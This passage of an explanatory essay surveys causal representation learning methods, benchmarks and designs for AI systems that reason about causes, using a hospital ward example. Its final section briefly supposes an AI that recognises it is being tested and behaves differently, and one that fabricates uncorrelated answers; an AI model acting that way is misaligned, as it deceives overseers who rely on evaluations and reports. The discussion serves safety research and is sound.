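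Some guarantees are weaker. In the simplest models that Hyvärinen and colleagues discuss, the system can recover only the square of each variable. If z₂ were positive for wind from the left and negative for wind from the right, the system could learn the wind's strength but not its direction.

### Labels and time

The first remedy is to give the system a second observation with each image. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) introduced iVAE, a method that receives each image x with a label u, such as the month or the place.

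For example, suppose sunshine and wind both have variance 1 in winter, but in summer the variance of sunshine rises to 4 while that of wind stays at 1. The covariance of a and b is half the difference between the two variances, which is zero in winter and (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 in summer. Since a and b each have variance 2.5 in summer, their correlation is then −1.5/2.5 = −0.6. A system that requires its variables to be independent in every season can therefore reject a and b.

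The general proof compares the probability of an image across labels. Taking logarithms and subtracting one label's log-probability from the others' cancels the difficult term, which describes how g stretches and squeezes the hidden variables, and leaves a set of linear equations. If there are more labels than variables, and the variables' distributions change in sufficiently different ways from label to label, these equations determine the variables up to a linear mixture. With further assumptions, usually only the variables' order and scale remain undetermined.

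The guarantee fails if summer multiplies both variances by four, because a and b are then independent in both seasons. The guarantee also requires that two different scenes never produce the same image, apart from added noise. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists further conditions, including unlimited data, an infinitely flexible model and training that finds the best possible solution.

For causal purposes, iVAE's biggest restriction is that the variables must be independent once the label is known. If sunshine warms the sand, sunshine and sand temperature are correlated within every month, so the assumption is false. iVAE therefore separates independent sources, which is only part of finding a causal model.

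CITRIS, a method by Phillip Lippe and colleagues, learns causal variables from a sequence of images and allows those variables to affect one another. According to *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025), CITRIS needs a label for each step showing which variable somebody intervened on. It also requires that each state depend only on the state before it, and that the rules for how one state leads to the next stay the same throughout.

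Suppose the notes record every time someone turned on a wind machine at the beach. Sunshine will follow its usual course at those steps, but the wind will not. The rotated variables a and b would both be disturbed whenever someone changed either the wind or the sunshine, so they don't match the notes.

CITRIS also assumes that no effect happens within a single time step. A light bulb comes on well before the next frame of an ordinary video, so a film of someone using a light switch would violate this assumption. The need for notes on which variable changed is a more basic problem, since nobody can write them without first having some list of the variables.

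### Pairs of images before and after a change

Brehmer and colleagues' method uses pairs of images from before and after a random intervention, without labels showing what changed. They assume that each intervention sets at most one variable, cuts that variable off from its usual causes, and leaves every other chance influence exactly as it was. They also assume that each variable is the target in some of the pairs. Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, they proved that the pairs determine the variables, the graph and the mechanisms, up to reordering and rescaling.

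An intervention on a cause also changes its effects, so the method can't just look for variables that change one at a time. Suppose temperature X affects ice-cream sales Y through Y = X + U, where U is chance. The method describes each scene by the chance values that would have produced it under the normal rules:

| Scene | Temperature | Sales | Chance value for temperature | Chance value for sales |
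|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| After someone heats the beach to 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| After someone fixes sales at 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Heating the beach changes both temperature and sales, but only one chance value. Fixing sales also changes only one chance value. A system can therefore search for a description of the images in which the two images in each pair differ in at most one number.

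The method gets from chance values to causal variables by using the fact that the intervention did not depend on the rest of the scene. The 9 in the last row depends on the temperature, because it is 10 − 1, but the 10 does not. The method looks for a transformation that removes this dependence. The transformation recovers sales as a variable, and because it has to involve temperature, it also reveals the arrow from temperature to sales.

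Brehmer and colleagues also tried learning an explicit graph along with the variables. Training often got stuck on wrong graphs, because the variables and the graph are each hard to find without the other. The version based on chance values avoids this by extracting the graph afterwards. It reliably recovered the variables and the graph from simple simulated images, including some of a robot arm pressing light switches that affect one another.

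Such pairs are hard to get outside a simulator. Two photographs of a beach taken a minute apart also differ in the clouds, the waves and the people walking past. *Causal Triplet* (2023), a benchmark with more realistic scenes, notes that earlier work often assumes that the same chance influences affect both images. A pair that met this assumption would show a real scene and a counterfactual version of it.

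### Experiments without matched pairs

*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022), by Ahuja and colleagues, sorts methods by Pearl's three levels. Methods like iVAE use observations, Brehmer and colleagues use counterfactual pairs, and Ahuja and colleagues work at the level in between, with data from interventions. For example, the system might receive one set of photographs from ordinary days and another from days when someone had changed the wind, with no photographs paired across the two sets. Chandler Squires, Julius von Kügelgen and their colleagues have also worked on this approach, which Gamella and colleagues call the most common in the field.

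The type of intervention matters. Suppose a system proposes two variables for the beach, sunshine and the total of sunshine and wind. On average, only the total is higher in the collection with more wind, while both are higher in a collection with more sunshine. We would expect the same pattern if sunshine caused the total, so the averages can't rule out this false description.

Now suppose we know that every intervention cuts its target off from its causes. According to the false description, someone who sets the wind is setting the total, so the total should be uncorrelated with the sunshine on those days. But the total still includes the sunshine, so the two are correlated and the system can reject the description. The system can't make this check if interventions only nudge a variable up or down.

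Gamella and colleagues chose Contrastive CRL, a method by Simon Buchholz and colleagues, to represent this group. It needs a set of images from an intervention on each variable. It assumes that the causal effects between variables are linear, with bell-curve noise, but allows g to be nonlinear. Under these conditions, it guarantees recovery of the variables and their graph. Its implementation also assumes that g is deterministic, so the same scene must always produce exactly the same image.

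### A test with coloured light

Researchers usually test these methods on artificial data they generate to fit their own assumptions. Gamella and colleagues instead used a real apparatus with known causes, a closed tunnel with a light source at one end, a camera at the other and two polarisers in between. The polarisers are filters that block more or less light depending on the angle between them. The five causal variables are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarisers.

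This should be an easy case. The camera records a coloured disc, whose colour depends almost linearly on the lights until the image is overexposed. The polarisers scale the brightness by roughly the squared cosine of the angle between them, and reflections around the edge of the image show each polariser's position. An ordinary network trained with labels recovered all five variables reliably, so the images contain the necessary information.

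The researchers set the five variables according to causal models that fitted each method's assumptions. They also built a simulator that produces very similar images without noise, to test whether the real camera caused any failures.

| Method and measure | Simulated images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive CRL, average correlation with the true variables (1 is best) | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Contrastive CRL, errors in the causal graph (0 is best) | 2.0 | 7.6 |
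| CITRIS, share of each true variable's variation explained by its own learned variable (1 is best) | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Contrastive CRL did fairly well on the simulated images but failed on the real ones, where it produced a very different graph in each of five runs. The main difference between the two sets is noise, such as the flicker of the lights and errors in the camera's sensor. This noise violates the assumption that the same scene always produces the same image, even though it doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what colour the light is. CITRIS failed on both sets.

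A third method, by Dingling Yao and colleagues, looks for the variables shared by different kinds of measurement of the same scene. It recovered the three colours from the images and the light sensors, but it couldn't recover a polariser's angle from the images and a sensor that measured that angle almost perfectly. The part of the system that processed the sensor data worked, but the part that processed the images missed the angle.

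Gamella and colleagues searched widely for good settings, reproduced earlier results to check their code, and got help from the developers of two of the methods. But they didn't use the true variables to choose the best model, as the original CITRIS procedure did, because nobody would have these in practice. They can't rule out that other network designs or more data would have helped.

Because the researchers chose how the five variables affected one another, the test covers only the assumptions about how variables turn into images, not those about how real variables cause one another. The failures are more worrying because the causal relationships satisfied each method's assumptions.

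Finding the causal graph is hard even when the variables are already known. *CausalArena* (2026) tests this on data from a light tunnel, some of it from interventions. GIES, an established algorithm, found 72% of the true arrows, but only 42% of the arrows it proposed were correct. *CDFM* (2026) reports strong results on light-tunnel data from a model trained entirely on artificial causal systems, but it too was given the measured variables.

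Detailed simulations are a compromise between toy data and real apparatus. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides about 200,000 images and 3 million video frames of scenes that include falling objects, robot arms and traffic, all with known causal variables. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) uses this benchmark to compare ordinary training objectives while keeping the causal assumptions fixed. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to give related images similar descriptions, matched the true variables better than an objective based on sorting images into clusters, scoring 0.36 against 0.16 on one measure. So the choice of ordinary training objective can strongly affect whether a method finds the causal variables.

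### Agents and world models

An agent already has some of the extra information because it sees events in order and knows its own actions. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses this information to learn variables from an agent's experience, and to learn which of them affect the image, the reward and one another.

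Yang and colleagues also apply the idea of sparse change. When the agent moves to a new task, the system first adjusts a few numbers that represent what has changed. In CoinRun, this is enough for a new background colour. If predictions are still poor, for example because the level contains a new kind of enemy, the system adds new variables. Yang and colleagues proved that the variables are individually identifiable under certain conditions, but their proof for the numbers that represent the change requires the state to evolve linearly, which is rare in video games.

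Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, add a causal module to existing world models. The module sits between the encoder and the part that predicts the next state, and makes the learned variables fit a causal graph. They tested it with eight world models in four simulated environments. In the main test, they changed one variable, such as the position of one of three bodies moving under gravity, and asked the model to pick out the resulting scene from a list. These are the average shares of correct first choices, calculated from their results:

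| Environment | Without the module | With the module | Models that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bodies under gravity | 12.4% | 23.7% | 0 of 8 |
| Chemistry | 25.0% | 28.3% | 3 of 8 |
| Two-dimensional shapes | 45.3% | 48.2% | 4 of 8 |
| Three-dimensional cubes | 25.8% | 26.9% | 3 of 8 |

The causal module may not account for most of the large gain in the first row, because Ding and colleagues also changed the training procedure. They tested the two changes separately on one of the models for the three bodies. The original model chose correctly 11.5% of the time. The new training procedure alone raised this to 27.7%, and adding the module raised it to 31.0%.

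The system also had a lot of help finding the variables, because Ding and colleagues aligned its learned variables with the simulator's true positions and velocities during training. Without this step, its accuracy at ordinary one-step prediction fell from 91% to 9%. Their identifiability theorem also assumes perfect alignment. The module could also make long forecasts worse. In the chemistry environment, it lowered average accuracy ten steps ahead from 87% to 71%.

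### Concepts inside language models

The rotation problem also affects attempts to find concepts in a language model. If the next layer only takes weighted sums of a list of activations, rotating the whole list and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves every prediction unchanged. A model can therefore represent both sun and wind without keeping them in separate activations.

Researchers who use probes avoid this problem by supplying labels. A linear probe can undo a rotation, so it can find the sun in a and b as easily as in z₁ and z₂. But it can find only what researchers have thought to look for. For example, they had to guess that the Othello network sorted discs into the current player's and the opponent's.

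Some kinds of extra information are easy to get from text. Anyone can replace "sunny" with "dull" in a story and keep every other word the same, which is much easier than photographing the same beach twice with identical waves. But changing one word may change more than one concept, since a reader might also expect the people in the duller story to be in a worse mood.

### Do capable systems need special methods?

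Richens and Everitt's theorem seems to justify this research. If an agent that copes with enough changes must have the information in a causal model, then an agent that sees only pixels must get that information from them. So any training process that produces such an agent from raw data must solve some version of the problem Schölkopf and colleagues set out.

This supports the goal, but not any particular method of reaching it. The theorem doesn't require an agent to store the separate variables that these methods try to produce. An agent could represent the beach by a and b, convert them to sunshine and wind when needed, and still act perfectly after every change.

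The main alternative is that large general models will acquire suitable representations through ordinary training. The impossibility results don't rule this out, because they concern arbitrary data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the structure of real data may lead a model to the right solution. Large models also receive much more than unlabelled images. Captions can serve as labels, videos show events in order, and an agent sees the world before and after each of its actions. iVAE, CITRIS and Brehmer and colleagues rely on roughly the same information in a cleaner form.

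The taxi network trained on random routes is good evidence that this can work, since nobody designed its training to find intersections. But the networks trained on shortest routes learned poor maps, so success seems to depend heavily on what varies in the data. If two variables always change together in training, a larger model won't tell them apart any better than a small one.

Identifiability theory is useful even if nobody uses the algorithms, because it shows which data would be enough to recover the causal variables. A company training a warehouse robot could use it to decide whether to vary the lighting and the box positions separately, or to film each scene before and after a single change.

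The case for the algorithms is weaker. They are supposed to produce systems with separate variables, which can adapt to a change by relearning only a few numbers. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable sign that models with better-separated variables needed fewer examples to learn a new task, though few of their models separated the variables well. In Ding and colleagues' test, the causal module added only about three percentage points beyond the new training procedure. In the light tunnel, an ordinary network trained with labels succeeded where all three specialised methods failed.

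Labelling the variables, where possible, is therefore probably better than using the specialised methods. These methods would be most valuable where nobody knows what the variables are, as with an unexplained disease, but there it is also hardest to check whether they have found the right ones.

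## Designs for an AI that reasons about causes

A system that has found the right variables still has to reason with them. Researchers have proposed several designs that differ mainly in where the causal assumptions come from and whether anyone can check them. A good test for all of them is the problem facing the doctor in Richens and Everitt's example, who moves to a ward where every patient has had the same treatment and must judge each patient's risk without experimenting.

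Suppose the risk is a dangerous infection, and the doctor can see only who has a fever. On the old ward, 40% of patients had the infection, and 90% of those patients had a fever, as did 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 patients, 360 had both the infection and a fever, and 60 had only a fever, so a patient with a fever had the infection with probability 360/420 ≈ 0.86.

The treatment on the new ward cures three quarters of infections but gives half of all patients a fever. Of 1,000 patients, 100 still have the infection, and 95 of them have a fever, as do 495 of the other 900. A patient with a fever now has the infection with probability 95/590 ≈ 0.16. An AI that does the doctor's job has to revise that probability from 0.86 to 0.16 using what it already knows about the treatment.

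### A causal graph with an inference engine

Pearl proposes an inference engine with three inputs: a graph of causal assumptions, a question, and data. The engine uses the graph to derive a formula for answering the question from the kind of data available. It then calculates the answer and checks how well the data fit the graph. If the graph and data don't determine an answer, the engine reports failure. Pearl thinks deep learning belongs in the calculation step, which is an ordinary estimation problem once there is a formula.

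For the ward, the graph has arrows from treatment to infection, from infection to fever, and from treatment to fever. The data come from the old ward's records and a trial of the treatment. The engine can calculate 0.16 from the graph and the data, and a colleague can check every step.

The trial may have taken place at another hospital with different patients. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, handle this with selection diagrams, causal graphs that mark each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two hospitals. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that its mechanism is the same in both.

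Suppose the treatment cures 90% of infections in younger patients and 60% in older ones. If 80% of the trial's patients were younger, the trial's overall cure rate was 84%. If only half the patients on the new ward are younger, the right figure there is 75%. The general formula is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z), summing over the age groups z

where the star marks the new ward. The formula takes the effect for each age group from the trial and the mix of ages from the ward.

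Suppose nobody recorded age, but both hospitals recorded language skills, which improve with age. Patients on the new ward have better skills. If that is because they are older, the trial's 84% cure rate needs correcting. If they are the same age and just learned the language sooner, the rate applies unchanged. The records could be identical in both cases, so the engine can't choose the right formula unless someone tells it why the hospitals differ.

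The accuracy of the answer therefore depends on the graph. If whoever drew it forgot that the treatment can cause fever, the engine would calculate 90 fevers among the 100 infected patients and 90 among the other 900, giving a risk of 0.50. The trial records could reveal this mistake, because the faulty graph implies that treated and untreated patients with the infection have fevers equally often. But someone has to draw a graph first, and a real ward has far more than three variables.

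### Planning with a learned world model

An agent can also learn to predict the results of its actions and choose between plans by simulating them. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, the agent has a causal model and treats a change of ward as an intervention. If someone tells the agent about the treatment, it updates the affected mechanisms and plans as usual.

If nobody mentions the treatment, the agent has to infer whether the patients have had it. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that they have. A patient with a fever then tests negative for the infection. This result has a probability of 0.14 without the treatment and 0.84 with it, so the agent's probability rises to 85%. A second such result raises it to 97%. The agent may still misjudge a few patients before it has enough evidence.

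Some changes look the same however long the agent watches. The paper's example is a fair coin that starts landing heads three quarters of the time. Someone may be turning half the tails into heads, or turning every tail into a head and half the heads into tails. Likewise, infections on the ward could fall from 400 to 100 because the treatment cures 300 of them, or because it cures all 400 and infects 100 healthy patients. A patient with a fever today faces the same risk either way, but the choice of whom to treat next is very different. The paper is purely theoretical.

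Language world models are much larger and make fewer assumptions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents two models, the larger with 397 billion parameters, that predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent. They take a description of the environment, the history so far and the agent's next action, such as a command typed into a terminal, and generate the text the agent would see next. The Qwen team trained the models on more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven settings, including web search, programming and Android phones. Practice in these simulated environments improved agents more than practice in real ones alone.

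A user can also tell the model about a change in advance. In one example, a computer has only 2 GB of free disk space, so installing a program should fail. However, the instructions also specify the error message, so the model doesn't have to work out the effect itself.

A medical version could read a patient's notes and a sentence about the treatment, then predict how the patient will do. Hospital records would be harder to learn from than the recordings of software agents. Those agents mostly saw the same text as the model, so little outside the record could have influenced both their actions and the results. But doctors notice a lot that never gets into the notes, and choose treatments accordingly. A model trained on hospital records could therefore attribute an outcome to a treatment when the outcome was caused by whatever led the doctor to choose that treatment.

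Other world models learn from video. *Abductive World Modeling via Causal Representation Learning* (2026) describes a model that first predicts a future state, then infers hidden factors that would explain how the scene got there. This improved accuracy on causal reasoning questions by 16.8% compared with V-JEPA 2, a leading video model, but it doesn't prove that the inferred factors are the real causes.

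### Networks trained on simulated causal models

Causal inference usually requires a new analysis for each problem. A researcher proposes a causal mechanism, chooses a suitable estimation method and trains it on the data. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) introduces an alternative, a pretrained network that takes in a whole dataset and estimates the effect without further training.

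Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, trained such a network on millions of random causal models. Each round of training had four steps:

1. Draw a random structural causal model.
2. Use it to generate a table of observations, as if nobody had intervened.
3. Intervene on the treatment in the same model for some new cases, and record the outcomes.
4. Give the network the table and the new cases' details from before the treatment, let it predict the outcomes, and adjust it to reduce the error.

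The network never sees the graph. It has only 7.3 million parameters and took 48 hours to train on a single graphics card.

On the ward, the doctor could give Do-PFN a table of past patients, some of whom had the treatment, and use it to predict outcomes for the new ones. But Do-PFN is designed for information from before the treatment. A patient who had a fever before the treatment had a 0.86 probability of having the infection, and a quarter of infections survive the treatment, so that patient's risk is now 0.21. If the doctor entered today's fever as a pre-treatment fever, even a perfect network would give 0.21 instead of the correct 0.16.

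The causal hierarchy theorem still applies to these networks. Three causal graphs fit the joint record of shorts and ice creams equally well. If all three were equally common in the simulated training data, an ideal network would average their predictions for a day when someone makes the man wear shorts, giving (0.50 + 0.35 + 0.35)/3 = 0.40. The true figure is 0.35, and a million more days of records would not bring the estimate closer. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Estimation* shows that the training assumptions of existing networks of this kind can cause a similar bias, which more data don't remove.

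When a hidden confounder made an effect impossible to determine, Do-PFN's predictions became suitably uncertain, although Robertson and colleagues tested this on simulated data. *CausalPFN* (Balazadeh Meresht, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025) avoids the ambiguity by training only on cases where the recorded variables account for all confounding. Its estimates of a treatment's effect could be badly wrong if doctors gave the treatment mostly to patients who looked ill in ways nobody recorded.

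In Robertson and colleagues' tests on six kinds of simulated problem, Do-PFN did about as well as methods that had the true graph. An independent comparison was less favourable. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, tested Do-PFN, CausalPFN and a third network, CausalFM, against TabPFN, a related network that only makes predictions. They combined TabPFN with standard causal formulas. These are typical errors on three datasets with partly simulated outcomes, calculated from their results:

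| Method | Medical records (ACIC 2016) | Job training, first comparison group | Job training, second comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-PFN | 5.6 | $19,300 | $9,000 |
| CausalFM | 4.9 | $20,600 | $9,300 |
| CausalPFN | 1.8 | $6,600 | $3,300 |
| TabPFN with a doubly robust formula | 1.1 | $6,500 | $3,900 |

The doubly robust formula combines a prediction of the outcome with a prediction of who gets the treatment. Its good results support Pearl's division of labour, in which the formula comes from causal assumptions and a network does the estimating. But the choice of formula matters. With two simpler formulas, TabPFN did worse than Do-PFN on the first job-training dataset.

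Jung and colleagues also tested the models by changing the simulated worlds. When they reversed the confounder's influence but left the treatment's effect alone, CausalPFN's estimates changed when they should have stayed the same. When they doubled the treatment's effect, Do-PFN's estimates didn't track the change well. The doctor has to respond to changes in the treatment's effect and ignore changes in the confounder's influence, so these failures matter more on the ward than average error does.

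Simulations could improve training because they can show how the same patient would do both with and without a treatment, which we can't observe in real patients. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) proposes training on both outcomes together, so that the chance variation they share cancels out.

### A language model with causal tools

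In Pearl's design, people have to draw the graph and prepare the data. A language model could do much of this. The 2025 survey *Causal MAS* describes Causal-Copilot, which takes a dataset and a question in plain language and chooses a method from a library of causal software. Another system, TrialGenie, uses health records to imitate a clinical trial.

On the ward, a language model could read the patients' notes and the list of the treatment's side effects, draw the graph, and use an inference engine to calculate 0.16. The doctor could then check the graph for missing arrows.

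The software around the model makes a big difference. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) compares five versions of one system, from a bare prompt to a full workflow. When the model had only the prompt, with a plan and a small sample of the data, it made up answers that had no correlation with the true effects. Another test is to find the effect of a real job-training programme, which an experiment estimated at $1,794. Because that figure is so well known, the researchers had to check that the model wasn't just reciting it.

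Code that runs can still give a wrong answer. *CausalVerify* (2026) checks whether language models' analyses reproduce a benchmark's reference results, and 15.5% of the analyses that ran without crashing failed the check. A model that left out the side effect on the ward would calculate 0.50 without any error message.

Where no suitable software exists, a system can learn a simulator. *One Life to Learn* (2025) describes a system that explores a game-like world without instructions and infers explicit rules for how it works. The researchers used these rules to simulate two plans in each of three scenarios. In one, they compared making a sword before fighting zombies with fighting without one. The better plan came out ahead in all three simulations, though random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

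### One general network

The last of the five designs has no separate causal part. A single network takes the patients' notes and a sentence about the treatment and outputs the risk. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) explains how ordinary text prediction could teach the network everything it needs. Text describes how people choose actions and what those actions lead to, so learning to predict it can provide both a policy and a world model. Text also describes people working out which action led to a result, which is useful for diagnosis.

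This design needs no list of variables and could use an odd remark in a nurse's notes. The best current models already do well on causal questions and on choosing machine learning experiments. But the doctor can't see whether the network allowed for the side effect or just gave a typical figure for a patient with a fever.

One check is to add a sentence saying that the treatment never causes fever. The answer should then rise from 0.16 to 0.50. If it doesn't change, the network isn't using the side effect correctly. But this tests only one arrow, and a causal model of a ward has many. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) point out in *Agentic Cognitive Depth* that if an agent's world model is kept outside the network, developers have something specific to inspect when it fails.

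### An AI that only explains and predicts

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes and answer questions but have no goals of its own. On the ward, it would weigh different explanations of the fevers and report a risk of 0.16, and the doctor would decide what to do. Bengio and colleagues also want researchers to use it to help build more capable AI safely, and they think using agents for this would be particularly dangerous.

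Researchers have suggested several ways to stop goals from emerging. One is to use a fixed training objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world, so that training doesn't reward the system for influencing events. Another is to ask only counterfactual questions about what would happen if nobody read the prediction. This avoids training the system on outcomes that its predictions have changed. For example, a warning about a patient may lead to extra care, and the warning looks wrong when the patient recovers. A system that learned from such results might come to favour predictions that make themselves come true.

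One objection is that anyone could turn such a system into an agent. A simple program could query the system for the risk under each possible treatment, order the treatment with the lowest risk, and repeat. Richens and Everitt's Theorem 3 implies that this would work well if the predictions came from an accurate causal model. Scientist AI would therefore be no safer than the people and programs using it.

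Another objection is that when observations fit several explanations, a system that never acts can only report its uncertainty and wait for someone else to run a trial. It could recommend which trial to run, but then its answers would start to influence the world again. Hospitals and companies may also prefer agents that do the whole job. Even so, a second opinion from a system with no stake in the outcome would be valuable on a hospital ward.

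### How the designs compare

| Design | Where the causal assumptions come from | What people can check | Main evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph and inference engine | The people who draw the graph | Every assumption and step | Proofs that the answers follow from the graph |
| Learned world model | Recorded actions and their results, or a given causal model | The simulated outcomes | Better software agents, but only theory for causal POMDPs |
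| Network trained on simulations | The simulated causal models | The simulations, but not the network's reasoning | Good results on simulated data, mixed results in independent tests |
| Language model with tools | Mostly text about the subject | The graph and the code | 15.5% of analyses that run fail a check |
| One general network | Everything in its training | Only its answers, without special tools | High scores on causal questions, and good choices of experiments |

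Nobody has tested all five designs on the same task, so readers can't use the last column to rank them. The designs with the clearest assumptions are generally the hardest to apply to large, messy problems. Richens and Everitt note that neural networks can use regularities that nobody could express as a causal graph, and that these may be enough in many real settings. A general network could therefore give a good answer where Pearl's engine would report failure.

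For the ward, a language model with causal tools currently looks like the best choice. It can draw on medical text to find the side effect, and it produces a graph that a doctor can correct. This works only if the software calculates the answer from the graph. A model that produces an answer first and then draws a graph to match is no easier to check than a general network.

### What a causal model could do for safety

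Richens and Everitt note that formal definitions of harm, intent and deception depend on causal models. On one common definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. The two treatments described earlier both leave 100 patients out of 1,000 infected, but one cures 300 people and infects nobody, while the other cures 400 and infects 100 who were healthy. An AI told only to minimise infections has no reason to prefer either, but the second treatment harms 100 people.

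Intent depends on why an agent acts. Suppose a hospital AI sends patients home early, which frees beds and causes some relapses. If the AI would stop once early discharges no longer freed beds, but would continue if they caused no relapses, it intended to free beds but not to cause relapses. Deception roughly means intentionally causing someone to believe something false, so a model of deception also needs variables for what people believe.

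A model recovered from the hospital AI would let reviewers simulate the AI's plans before anyone carried them out. If the model predicted the relapses, reviewers would know that the AI had the information to foresee them. If the model had no arrow from the treatment to fever, reviewers would have found a mistake that could put patients at risk. Richens and colleagues also mention that access to an agent's world model helps people predict its behaviour where safety is critical.

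However, recovering a model can take a huge number of experiments, and reviewers have to choose the variables first. If they include only infections and fevers, the model can't reveal an attempt to mislead the doctor. If the agent could tell that reviewers were testing it, it might choose differently than it would on the ward, and the reviewers would recover the wrong model.

The proofs about changed environments show that the effects of interventions can be recovered, but generally not counterfactuals, which the definition of harm requires. A randomised trial that tested patients only after treatment would find 10% infected after either treatment, and a model that was right only about interventions would predict the same. To judge harm, reviewers would also need to know which patients were infected beforehand.

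The method also recovers only what affects the agent's payoff. If the hospital AI's reward depends on free beds, and some patients relapse at home without returning, its choices may reveal nothing about those relapses. A recovered model is therefore likely to leave out side effects that developers forgot to include in the goal. Asking the AI to pursue other goals could reveal more, but only if it is good at them.
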